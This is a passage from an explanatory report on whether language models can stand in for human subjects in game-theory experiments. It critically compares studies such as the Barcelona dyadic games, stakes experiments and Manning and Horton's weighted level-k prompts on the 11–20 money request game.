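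Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these critics. A later paper, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), bears on whether Centaur is useful despite the criticisms. In it, AI agents developed theories from fifty experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The theories were then tested in ten experiments with real people, and the paper reports that theories built this way can generalise to humans. In those experiments people chose between pairs of options with no opponent, so the paper did not test whether the method works for strategic choices.

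## Re-running published experiments with simulated players

Researchers can re-run a published experiment with an ordinary language model, without the training on 10.7 million recorded choices that Centaur needed. They give the model the instructions that the human subjects had, collect many answers, each from a fresh run, and compare the distribution of those answers with the distribution in the human data. If the two match, the model might also predict how people would play games that nobody has played yet.

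The approach goes back to two papers from 2023. One is *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* by John Horton, who later co-wrote *General Social Agents*. Horton gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money each of the two gets. According to a summary by Cera Palatsi and colleagues, the most advanced version of GPT-3 always chose the largest total payoff when it had no persona. People's choices vary much more, so to reproduce them Horton had to mix simulated subjects, telling 52% to be selfish, 32% to care about the total payoff and 15% to care about equality.

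In the other paper, *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) require that neither the procedure nor the model's training data include results from the experiment being re-run, because the model might simply repeat them. They admit that this is hard to enforce. When they re-ran Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure orders people to give someone electric shocks, they added a new scenario that the model could not have memorised. The model's obedience rate was 75%, compared with 65% for Milgram's subjects. They also asked models to guess quantities as a crowd of people would. GPT-4 often gave the exact answer, whereas people's guesses vary, so its greater knowledge made it a worse simulated subject.

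### The Barcelona games

Cera Palatsi and colleagues re-ran an experiment that covered far more games. The human data come from *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016). Over two days in December 2014, 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played on tablets, about 25 at a time. Each visitor played 13 to 18 rounds. In every round the software picked a new opponent and one of 121 games, with T from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10. The visitors made 8,366 decisions, or about 69 per game. They earned one lottery ticket for every 40 points, and the prizes were four shopping vouchers worth €50 each.

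Players learned the outcome of each round before the next one started, so only their first choices are strictly initial play. Their later choices may reflect what they had learned about other visitors.

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort the players by how often they cooperated in each type of game. It found five groups, and a one-line rule describes each of them:

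- Optimists (20%) cooperate when T is below R, going for the best possible result.
- Pessimists (21%) cooperate when S is above P, avoiding the worst possible result.
- Envious players (30%) cooperate only in Harmony games where S is at least as large as T, so that the other player can't end up ahead.
- Trustful players (17%) nearly always cooperate.
- Undefined players (12%) cooperate about half the time, with no clear pattern.

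Combining these rules gives a forecast. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, only the trustful players and half of the undefined ones cooperate, so the predicted cooperation rate is 23%. The table compares the forecasts with what people did.

| Game | People | Nash equilibrium | Mixture of the five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 29% | 0% | 23% |
| Snowdrift | 40% | 50% | 44% |
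| Stag Hunt | 46% | 50% | 43% |
| Harmony | 80% | 100% | 87% |

The group sizes come from the same players, so the last column isn't a test on new data. But it sets a useful standard for a language model, since five short rules come within seven points of the human average in every type of game.

### From the instructions to a recorded choice

Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 (Meta), Mistral, and Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba), each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first used the festival's instructions almost unchanged. The models gave friendly, conversational answers that took little account of the payoffs, so the researchers rewrote the instructions several times, reading the answers each time to correct apparent misunderstandings.

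They cut the background about the experiment and stressed that the game had a single round, because the models had been cooperating to influence later rounds. They dropped words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" because these words made the models recite textbook game theory. They told the models that only their own points counted towards the prize, since the models often defected in Harmony games to beat the other player. They also replaced the lottery tickets with 10 euros per point.

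The last two changes make the comparison with people less direct. Wanting to come out ahead is also a human motive, and Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues use it to explain the largest of their five groups. The prize also became much bigger. Two players who both cooperated would now earn €100 each from one game, whereas a typical visitor left the festival with two lottery tickets.

The researchers then had to turn each reply into a recorded choice. They tried four methods, each adding something to the one before:

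1. The model answers with only the label of its choice. Llama's cooperation looked almost random across the games.
2. The model writes a long answer, and Qwen reads it and picks out the choice. Llama now cooperated more in Harmony games.
3. The instructions also tell the model to group the four outcomes by its own choice and compare the payoffs in each group. Llama cooperated more where S was at least as large as T, and less where T was above R.
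4. Qwen first checks the long answer for wrong arithmetic, misread rules and choices that contradict the reasoning. If it finds any, the model has to play the game again. Llama's pattern now looked much like the human one.

Qwen labeled long answers reliably, matching the researchers' own labels on 97 of 100. The logic check was harder to apply because hardly any answers passed it in some games, and the software kept requesting new ones without end. The researchers switched the check off for a game when this happened, which left up to a quarter of the answers unchecked in some games, mostly those where S and T were high.

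### How close the match is

The table gives the final results for the 121 games. Each model played each game 20 times. Errors are squared errors in the cooperation rate.

| Forecast | Average cooperation | Error against people | Correlation with people | Error against Nash | Correlation with Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.402 | 0.031 | 0.89 | 0.089 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.568 | 0.065 | 0.79 | 0.036 | 0.93 |
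| Mistral | 0.722 | 0.091 | 0.70 | 0.182 | 0.60 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.096 | 0.78 | – | – |

People's average cooperation rate was 0.480, the only measure on which Nash equilibrium came closer to them than Llama did. Qwen played much as equilibrium theory prescribes, so it predicted the behavior of the people in Barcelona less accurately than Llama did.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues compared the models only with Nash equilibrium, which did worse than a coin flip on Zhu and colleagues' games. Whether Llama beats a coin flip here can be worked out from the published figures. For any two sets of cooperation rates with means $m_1$ and $m_2$, standard deviations across games $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $r$,

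$$\text{squared error} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2 + (m_1 - m_2)^2$$

The equilibrium rates follow from the payoffs alone, and their standard deviation over the 121 games is about 0.44. Combining this with the equilibrium's error and its correlation with the human rates gives a standard deviation of about 0.20 for the human rates. The equation has a second solution, 0.48, but that would require almost everyone or almost no one to cooperate in nearly every game. A forecast of 50% cooperation in every game therefore has a squared error of about 0.04.

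Llama's error of 0.031 is a little under a quarter lower than the coin flip's. Qwen, Mistral and Nash equilibrium do worse than the coin flip. On Zhu and colleagues' games, a level-1 model with quantal response and risk aversion had an error three quarters lower than the coin flip's, but they had fitted its parameters to the same collection of games. Up to half of Llama's error could be sampling noise, since 20 plays by the model and 69 choices by people together add at most 0.016.

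Llama's correlation of 0.89 is more impressive. Llama mostly gets the order of the games right but exaggerates the differences between them, with cooperation rates that have a standard deviation of about 0.31. Shrinking those differences by the best amount and correcting the average would reduce its error to about 0.008, compared with 0.016 for Nash equilibrium and 0.015 for Qwen after the same correction. Llama's predictions therefore seem to contain some information about which games make people cooperate. But the correction requires human data, which a forecaster of an untested game would have to take from other games.

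### How much of the match came from the researchers' choices

Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried several versions of the step-by-step instructions on the games where S is at least as large as T, and kept the one that made Llama and Mistral cooperate most. They chose the wording of the logic check in the same way. They reasoned that cooperation is the only sensible choice in those games, and it's true that a player there never earns less by cooperating.

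But 21 of the 121 scored games are of this kind, and high cooperation in these games is also the main similarity the researchers report between Llama and people. Since they had selected the instructions to produce this cooperation, finding it in the final results is weak evidence that Llama resembles people. They didn't select for closeness to the human data, though, and the selection didn't directly involve the other 100 games. The instructions' wording could still be overfitted to this grid.

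The logic check raises a different problem, because people make mistakes too. In Harmony games, defecting always earns the player fewer points than cooperating, but people still defected 20% of the time. Some of them may have misread the payoffs or made the kind of error that the check removes. A simulated subject that has to replay the game after a mistake can't reproduce those choices.

The check may also push answers towards the textbook solution. Its instructions to Qwen include six worked examples. The three examples of good reasoning all end with the option that pays more whatever the other player does. In the three bad examples, one player leans towards the worse option, one leaves the choice open, and one prefers the better option but gets a payoff wrong and calls the game a gamble. Qwen's own choices were also closer to equilibrium than the other models' choices. But the written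 criteria cover only arithmetic, the rules and consistency, so a carefully argued unselfish choice should pass. The researchers don't report how often the check rejected each option, which would help show whether it favoured the textbook solution.

The result also depends on the choice of model. Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried three models with four methods, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a pattern of cooperation close to the human one. They show all twelve, so readers can see how much the combination matters. If they had shown only Llama with the fourth method, the result would look much stronger, though the evidence would be the same.

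Psychologists call this kind of freedom analytic flexibility. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured it on questionnaires, not games, by building simulated samples with 252 combinations of reasonable choices. The samples varied widely in how well they matched people, and some that did well on one measure did badly on another. The journal version includes a second test, on a published study of simulated survey respondents, where the correlation between human and simulated results ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across 66 alternative set-ups. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, propose that researchers run every defensible version of a prompt and report how much each choice matters. Their test on political survey questions had 2,592 combinations across six models.

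The best protection against a model recalling published results is to make the forecast before anyone has the human data. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had Llama play 320 further games, with S and T ranging from 0 to 20, and preregistered the design of a human experiment to test its answers. Memory of the original experiment can't help Llama with these games, although the Barcelona data are public and Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues' file lists all of every player's choices.

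Llama and equilibrium theory make clearly different predictions for some of the new games. In a game with T = 12 and S = 14, equilibrium cooperation is 82%, and swapping the two numbers lowers it to 64%. Llama's cooperation is high in the first game and drops sharply in the second. Nobody appears to have published human results for these games yet, but an experiment with a few hundred participants could show which forecast is closer.

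### Changing the size of the stakes

Paying a simulated subject 10 euros per point can distort the results unless the model reacts to money as people do. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) tested this in *Homo-Silicus*, using a Prisoner's Dilemma from a 2016 study by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues. In that study, 162 Japanese students each played 30 games against strangers. In each game, a student received 100, 200 or 400 yen and could keep the money or send it to the other player, who would get double. The students cooperated less when the sums were larger.

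Polachek and colleagues told three models to imagine being a Japanese student and to answer with a single letter. They used 400 simulated subjects per model, each playing once at every stake.

| Starting sum | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | 53% | 8% | 57% |
| 200 yen | 60% | 9% | 60% |
| 400 yen | 64% | 7% | 65% |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini matched the students fairly well at 100 yen, but their choices moved in the wrong direction when the stakes changed. GPT-4 nearly always defected, as equilibrium theory prescribes, regardless of the stakes.

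The order of the games affected the models' cooperation more than the sums did. All three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, whatever the stakes. Polachek and colleagues used four of the six possible orders. The 100-yen game came last in two of them, and the other two games came last once each, so the low cooperation at 100 yen could be partly an effect of position. Position can't explain the difference between 200 and 400 yen, because each of these games came first, second and third as often as the other, but that difference is only about four points and could easily be chance. The comparison doesn't show whether the students cooperated less in later games.

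A small change in wording had a large effect on some models. When a second version of the instructions called the two options "Strategy A" and "Strategy B", GPT-4 stopped cooperating entirely, across nearly 1,200 answers. This fits Cera Palatsi and colleagues' observation that words like "strategies" prompt a textbook answer. Polachek and colleagues found GPT-3.5 the most sensitive of the three models to the wording, but one of its figures is doubtful. Their table gives 80% cooperation at 200 yen, although 217 cooperative answers out of 372 is 58%. A total of 272 would give 80%.

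These models are now old, so *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the other player can't reject the offer. People often reject offers below 20%, so human proposers typically offer more in the ultimatum game, about 40%, than in the dictator game.

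Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than when the other player had no power to refuse. They were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and, except at the highest stake, GPT-3.5. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the reverse. Newer models were not reliably better, since Sonnet 4.5 is more recent than Opus 4.1.

DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing in almost every dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. A proposer who cares only about money should offer this little to a responder who also cares only about money. But this offer is a poor prediction of what people offer, and it would earn little against real people, who tend to reject such low offers.

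The human data on stakes come from an experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues in Northeast India, with 916 participants and sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Proposers offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and asked each model 150 times in every condition. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily as the stakes rose, and it offered much less than people throughout.

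The models also did poorly on two further checks. In the human experiment, proposers' initial wealth had no significant effect on their offers. Nine of the ten models offered less when the instructions gave them some initial wealth, although the effect was very small for three of them. Polachek and colleagues also added a sentence asking the models to behave as a human would. Seven models then offered more, but most of these were already offering more than people did, so the change did not bring them closer to human offers.

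### The Prisoner's Dilemma over many rounds

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people over 100 rounds. The human data came from a 2022 experiment in which some participants kept the same partner and others got a new one each round. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. This makes sense because a player can reward or punish only a partner who stays.

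None of the models showed a drop like this. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions. Falcon and Gemma stayed above 87%, and Gemma's five-point fall was the largest of any model. Llama and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28.0% to 50.0%. Gao and Raffo describe Phi as relatively close to people with fixed partners, but their figures are 28.0% for Phi and 56.1% for people. They may have compared Phi with the human rate for changing partners, which is close to Phi's 28.0%.

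Qwen earned 300 points with a fixed partner, while the average person earned about 212. Two copies of a model that always cooperates score very well together, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how two strangers would play.

These numbers are limited evidence because Gao and Raffo appear to have run each model once per condition, and they did no significance tests. Blue also always meant cooperation and always came first in the instructions, so a model that tends to pick the first option would look cooperative. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had guarded against this by assigning the labels at random.

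Both studies used the same version of Qwen. In the Barcelona games its choices followed Nash equilibrium closely, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting, but in Gao and Raffo's games it never defected. Repetition might explain this for fixed partners, since cooperation can be worthwhile when the same two players meet again. It doesn't explain why Qwen always cooperated even when its partner changed every round. More likely causes are the wording, the labels and the requirement to answer with one letter. So findings such as "Qwen plays rationally" or "Qwen over-cooperates" describe how the model behaves under one set of instructions.

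A good match in average cooperation can also hide differences between individuals. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, re-ran a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in which each participant played with several neighbours in a network at once. Although the game has more than two players, each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from two-person games with each neighbour. The researchers tried nine open models on one network and chose a version of Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its average cooperation was closest to the human data.

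The chosen model reproduced the overall course of the experiment, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Its simulated subjects varied much less than the people did. On a regular grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated 37% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points between individuals. The model's average was 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. When the neighbours changed every round, the standard deviation was 21 points for people and 5 for the model. Varying the model's randomness setting or giving it personas made little difference.

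Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the simulated subjects with players who chose at random, because some of the original participants may have done so. This made the fluctuations in cooperation on the fixed networks more like those in the human data, but the remaining simulated subjects still reacted to their neighbours' choices differently from how people did.

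## Agents fitted to one game and tested on its variants

Simulated subjects built from one language model tend to give similar answers, as they did in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' network games. Researchers can counter this by giving agents different instructions and weighting the mixture to match human data, but the mixture may then match only those data. Two research groups have tested language models on the same small game, and one of them tried the mixture method and tested it on games not used in the fitting.

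### The 11–20 money request game

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game to show, from a player's choice, how many steps ahead the player had reasoned. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives the amount requested. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

Asking for 20 brings the most guaranteed money, so it is the natural level-0 choice. A player who expects 20 does best by asking for 19, which pays 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so a request for 17 suggests a level-3 player. Unlike in the Stag Hunt, the forecast barely depends on the level-0 rule, because 19 would still be the best reply if level-0 players chose at random.

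No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because one player can always gain by undercutting the other or by going back up to 20. In the mixed equilibrium, every request that players use must earn 20 on average, the amount a player gets for certain by asking for 20. Asking for 19 earns $19 + 20\,p_{20}$, where $p_{20}$ is the share of players who ask for 20, so $p_{20}$ must be 5%. The same reasoning gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

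Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. They gave two variants to other students:

- In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. This makes 20 a little more attractive.
- In the costless version, every number below 20 guarantees 17 shekels, so going one step lower costs nothing extra.

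The table shows the percentage of players choosing each number.

| | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, basic and cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students, basic (108) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Students, cycle (72) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| Equilibrium, costless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
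| Students, costless (53) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |

In the basic game, 74% of the students chose 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. When they wrote down their reasons afterwards, nearly all those who chose 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning, as did 77% of those who chose 17. Students who chose 11 to 16 often said they had guessed, and only one described four steps of reasoning. In the best-fitting level-k model, 32% of players choose at random. Of the rest, 5% are level-0, 13% level-1, 39% level-2 and 43% level-3.

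The cycle version has the same equilibrium as the basic game, yet the share choosing 19 rose from 12% to 47%. The costless version produced a similar shift. Players took fewer steps when further steps were free, although Arad and Rubinstein had suspected that people stop at 17 because each further step costs a shekel. They attribute this to the wording, which draws attention to 20.

### Models that ask for 19

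Gao, Burtch and colleagues gave the basic game to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025). They ran each model in 1,000 separate sessions and compared its answers with those of the 108 students.

GPT-4's request was 19 every time. Claude 3 Opus's was nearly always 19, and Claude 3 Sonnet's was nearly always 20. These models' requests varied less than the students' had, while GPT-3.5's varied more. The larger models were no closer to people than the smaller ones.

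Asking for 19 was not good play against these students, because it would have earned about 20 shekels on average, while asking for 17 would have earned about 23.

Gao and colleagues measured how closely the distributions matched using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Unlike KL divergence, it is never infinite, and on their scale it runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69. They did not score a forecast that gives each of the ten numbers a 10% share, but calculating its score from the students' choices gives 0.14.

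| Set-up | Divergence from the students |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, told to be a human player | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |
| Centaur | 0.20 |
| *Equal shares for all ten numbers* | *0.14* |
| GPT-4, given Arad and Rubinstein's article | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on the students' choices | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the students' choices | 0.015 |

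Only three of the 64 reported set-ups did better than equal shares, and all three had access to the students' results. Even Centaur did worse than equal shares.

The researchers tried most of the usual ways to improve a model's answers. Asking it to reason step by step, or telling it that the task mattered for someone's career, rarely helped. Giving the models three worked examples made their answers cluster around those examples. Changing the language also changed the answers; GPT-4, for example, moved from 19 to 20 when the rules were in Chinese. The researchers also collected new answers from 143 Americans, along with details such as their age, income and religion, and gave those details to the models as personas. This did not make the models' answers more varied or more human.

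Fine-tuning did work for GPT-4o, whose answers the researchers could not distinguish statistically from the students' (p = 0.34). But they trained it on the same 108 choices they scored it against, so the result doesn't show whether the model can predict choices it hasn't seen.

They also checked for training contamination by asking models to recite the rules of two games. The models succeeded 75–100% of the time for a famous game in which players guess two-thirds of the average guess, but the best model succeeded only 2.9% of the time for the 11–20 game. A model could have absorbed the results of the 11–20 game without being able to recite its rules, but memory probably helped much less than it would in a better-known game.

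### Ten prompts and their weights

Manning and Horton began from the same failure, a baseline GPT-4o agent that asked for 19 in 87% of its plays. They reasoned that demographic personas don't help a model make a strategic choice, but that instructions based on a theory of strategic choice might.

They wrote ten prompts, most describing a kind of level-k player. Each began by telling the model that it was a human with the usual cognitive biases. All except the prompt for random low numbers also explained what a k-level thinker is. The agent first reasoned through a few possible situations in character, and in a second step it named its number. They ran each prompt 100 times, which gave ten distributions of answers.

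The next step was to find the best mixture. If $P$ is the students' distribution, $\hat P_\theta$ the distribution from prompt $\theta$, and $w_\theta$ the weight on that prompt, the weights solve

$$\min_{w}\; d\Big(P,\ \sum_{\theta} w_\theta \hat P_\theta\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\theta} w_\theta = 1,\quad w_\theta \ge 0$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance. If one prompt always led to 19 and another always to 17, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would forecast that 30% of people choose 19 and 70% choose 17. For $d$, Manning and Horton compared cumulative shares, meaning the share of players who ask for 11 or less, 12 or less, and so on. With this measure, forecasting 18 for someone who chose 17 costs less than forecasting 20.

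| Prompt | Weight |
|---|---|
| Varies between levels 1, 2 and 3 | 0.469 |
| Varies between levels 0 and 5 | 0.339 |
| Picks randomly among lower numbers, thinking this is the best way to win | 0.114 |
| Level 0, taking the most guaranteed money | 0.065 |
| Varies between levels 0 and 4 | 0.013 |
| Four other ranges of levels, and "Homo Economicus" | 0 |

The result resembles Arad and Rubinstein's own estimate, with most players between levels 1 and 3 and some choosing more or less at random. The prompts had an advantage, though, because Manning and Horton knew the students' results when they wrote the one about lower numbers, which describes what the students who guessed had done. Their method also allows revising and refitting the prompts if the first fit is poor.

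They then assigned 1,000 agents to the prompts in these proportions. On the basic game, the KL divergence between agents and students was 0.3, compared with 2.7 for the baseline agent. They had fitted the weights only to the basic game, so the scores on the two variants matter more.

### What the scores on the variants show

The KL figures here are on a different scale from those earlier in the report. Manning and Horton appear to have used base-2 logarithms, which make every figure 1.44 times larger than natural logarithms would, and to have replaced zero probabilities with 0.00001. These choices reproduce the divergences they give between the three sets of students. The table adds two forecasts that they did not test, scored on the same scale. One gives equal shares to all ten numbers, and the other is Arad and Rubinstein's best-fitting level-k model, with its proportions from the basic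 game left unchanged.

| Forecast | Basic (fitted) | Costless | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| *Equal shares* | *0.78* | *0.88* | *1.18* |
| *Level-k formula fitted to the basic game* | *0.09* | *0.62* | *0.75* |
| Weighted agents | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The weighted agents' error was 84% lower than the baseline's on the costless version and 71% lower on the cycle version. The baseline is a weak comparison, since predicting equal shares for every choice gives a smaller error on two of the three games. The level-k formula is a stronger comparison and fits the basic game better than the agents do, but its error on each variant is more than twice theirs. On these variants, then, telling a language model about level-k reasoning produced better forecasts than applying the formula directly.

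The scores don't show why. Manning and Horton take the result as a sign that the agents captured something general about how people reason, and they stress how differently people played the three games. They calculate a divergence of 1.26 between the basic and costless games. But about 60% of that figure comes from the seven students who asked for 11 or 13 in the basic game, numbers that no one chose in the costless game, so the figure depends heavily on the tiny value used in place of zero.

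The choices in the three games are similar enough that a single forecast could do well on all of them. A blend of 40% of the basic shares and 60% of the costless shares would score 0.25, 0.13 and 0.19, slightly better than the agents each time. Building that blend requires the costless results, so it doesn't diminish the agents' success as forecasters. But because a single forecast can do this well, the agents' good scores on all three games don't prove that they adjusted to the new rules. Better evidence would be a rise in the agents' share of 19s from the basic game to the variants, about as large as the rise among the students.

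### Control agents and overfitted prompts

A researcher with enough prompts to choose from can almost always find a mixture of them that matches a set of human choices. To show that such a match can mean little, Manning and Horton applied the same fitting procedure to three sets of deliberately irrelevant prompts.

The first set consisted of 20 historical figures. The procedure put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar and the rest on Confucius. The second set consisted of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, and the procedure put all the weight on ENFP. Neither set came close to matching the students' choices, even on the game it was fitted to, with KL divergences of 2.16 and 2.36. Changing the character hardly changed the model's answer, so no mixture of characters could produce the variety in the human data.

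The third set had ten agents, each told to always pick one particular number. The best weights are the shares of students who picked each number, which give a perfect fit, with a KL divergence of 0. These agents produce the same distribution of choices in every game. Manning and Horton report that they did worse than the baseline on both variants. However, the students' published shares imply a slightly lower error than the baseline's on the cycle version, about 0.86 against 0.95, though that is still three times the weighted agents' error.

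Testing on a random split of the data, the usual safeguard against overfitting, would have missed this. If a researcher splits the 108 students at random into two halves, fits the "always pick" agents to one half and tests them on the other, the agents pass, because both halves played the same game and their choices differ only by chance. A random split can show whether a forecast is overfitted to individual players, but not whether it depends on the particular game.

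Manning and Horton give a simpler example with the dictator game. Suppose people with $20 to divide give away between $6 and $9. The prompt "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" would match their choices, and also those of any random half of them. That prompt makes no sense in a game with $5, whereas "You are self-interested but fair" might fit the $20 game equally well and still apply to the $5 game.

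They therefore fit on one game and test on another that people probably approach in a similar way. How strict the test is depends on how different the second game is. They admit that there is no rule for deciding when two games are similar enough, or different enough, for the test to be informative. Zhu and colleagues' held-out games, which have new payoffs from the same generator, are a middle case.

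### Four new games

The variants have a weakness as a test, because their results were published in 2012. Manning and Horton therefore wrote four new games, preregistered the prompts and weights, and collected all the agents' answers before any person played.

Three of the games were the basic, costless and cycle versions with the numbers 1 to 10, points instead of shekels, and a bonus of 10 points. The fourth was a basic version with the numbers 1 to 7. The researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, and 955 passed the validation check, about 240 per game. Each received $1 and had a 10% chance of being paid a dollar for every point.

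The weighted agents' KL divergence was between 53% and 73% lower than the baseline's in the four games. Their lowest was 0.16, on the 1–7 game. None of the three control sets beat the baseline in more than two of the four games. The weighted agents also did better than the baseline on three other measures of distance, except that the baseline was slightly better on the costless game by the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift along the number line to become the other.

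Manning and Horton also subtracted 10 from each of the students' 2012 choices and used the results to predict what the new Prolific players would choose in the three matching games. The agents predicted these choices better than the student data did in the basic and cycle games, and in one case the agents' error was half as large.

The two groups played quite differently. In the basic game, the new players most often chose 8, while the students had most often chosen the equivalent of 7. In the costless game, the new players most often chose 10 and the students 9. In the cycle game, the new players spread their choices more evenly than the students did.

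Several things changed at once between the two experiments. The students sat in a classroom and all received their winnings, while the Prolific players were online and most got only the flat fee. The bonus is also half as large, but a step down still costs one unit, so a player needs to be twice as confident of undercutting the other for the step to be worthwhile. In equilibrium, players of the 1–10 game never go below 7, whereas half the players of the original game go below the equivalent number. Some of the difference may also come from the people, since the 143 Americans who played the original game for Gao and colleagues reasoned less deeply than the Israeli students.

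The comparison is slightly biased against the old student data. None of the 108 students chose 12 in the basic game, so their data give the number 2 a probability of zero, which KL divergence penalizes heavily. A thousand agents with varied instructions are likely to leave fewer numbers unchosen. Smoothing the students' shares, as Manning and Horton do with other forecasts in a later test on 1,500 games, would have made the comparison fairer.

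Even so, the finding is useful for anyone who would rather trust human data than a simulation, because results from one group of people playing one version of a game can poorly predict how another group plays a near copy.

### Tuning numbers inside a prompt

Weighting prompts works only if the researcher can list the candidate prompts. In an appendix, Manning and Horton try another method, in which a search procedure adjusts the numbers in a prompt template.

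They applied it to games about sharing money from a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In the simplest of these, one player chooses how much each player gets, for example 600 for themselves and 400 for the other, or 300 and 700. The template gives each agent a rating from 1 to 10 on three traits: concern for the total payoff, self-interest and dislike of inequality. The researchers used three agents, so the search had nine numbers to set. It tried 20 combinations, using the results so far to choose the next, and scored each combination on six games together.

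The winning agents had the ratings (7, 10, 10), (3, 1, 3) and (1, 10, 2). The third is recognisably selfish. The first combines the highest possible self-interest with the highest possible dislike of inequality, which is hard to picture in a real person. It is safer to read the ratings as settings that made GPT-4o's answers fit than as descriptions of three types of people.

On the six games, the agents' choices differed from people's by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 42 for the baseline. The researchers then tested 20 two-stage games, in which player A either takes a fixed split or lets player B choose between two others. The published human choices for these games also allow a comparison with a 50/50 forecast.

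| Average error, in percentage points | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 52 | 29 |
| *50/50 forecast* | *21* | *27* |
| Tuned agents | 17 | 15 |

The tuned agents predict player B's play clearly better than a coin flip does. For player A, their gain over the baseline is large mostly because the baseline is so bad.

Manning and Horton preregistered the last test and recruited 494 people for it. It used eight new games in which one of three players decides for the whole group. The tuned agents' average error was 20.6 points, 21% lower than the baseline's 25.9. The improvement was much smaller on these games, which were the furthest from the ones used for tuning. Agents tuned on irrelevant traits (fondness for the sitcom *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and skill at swimming) did no better than the baseline.

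### Dependence on GPT-4o

All of Manning and Horton's simulations use GPT-4o, the default in their software, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. The method would work with any model, but the weights may not carry over. A weight of 0.469 on one prompt was fitted to GPT-4o's responses to that prompt, and another model could respond quite differently to "level 1, 2 and 3". Anyone using a different model would need to fit the weights again and repeat the checks on the variants.

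The same model's choices may also change over time. When Gao and colleagues repeated their experiment after about six months, Claude 3 Sonnet had switched from asking for 20 almost every time to asking for 19.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on games related to the 11–20 game, one of which has five players in a ring. The experiment varies the opponents' level of reasoning, so it measures whether a model can find the best reply to a given kind of player, not whether it can predict how people choose.

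Manning and Horton both declare a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that makes software for running simulated subjects, and Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic, so they have a stake in simulations working well. Preregistration limits how much this could have influenced the results on the new games, because they fixed the agents and collected the agents' answers before the human data existed. It protects less against bias in the choice of baseline, and theirs often does worse than equal shares, which makes any improvement look larger.

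## Tests on games drawn at random from a large family

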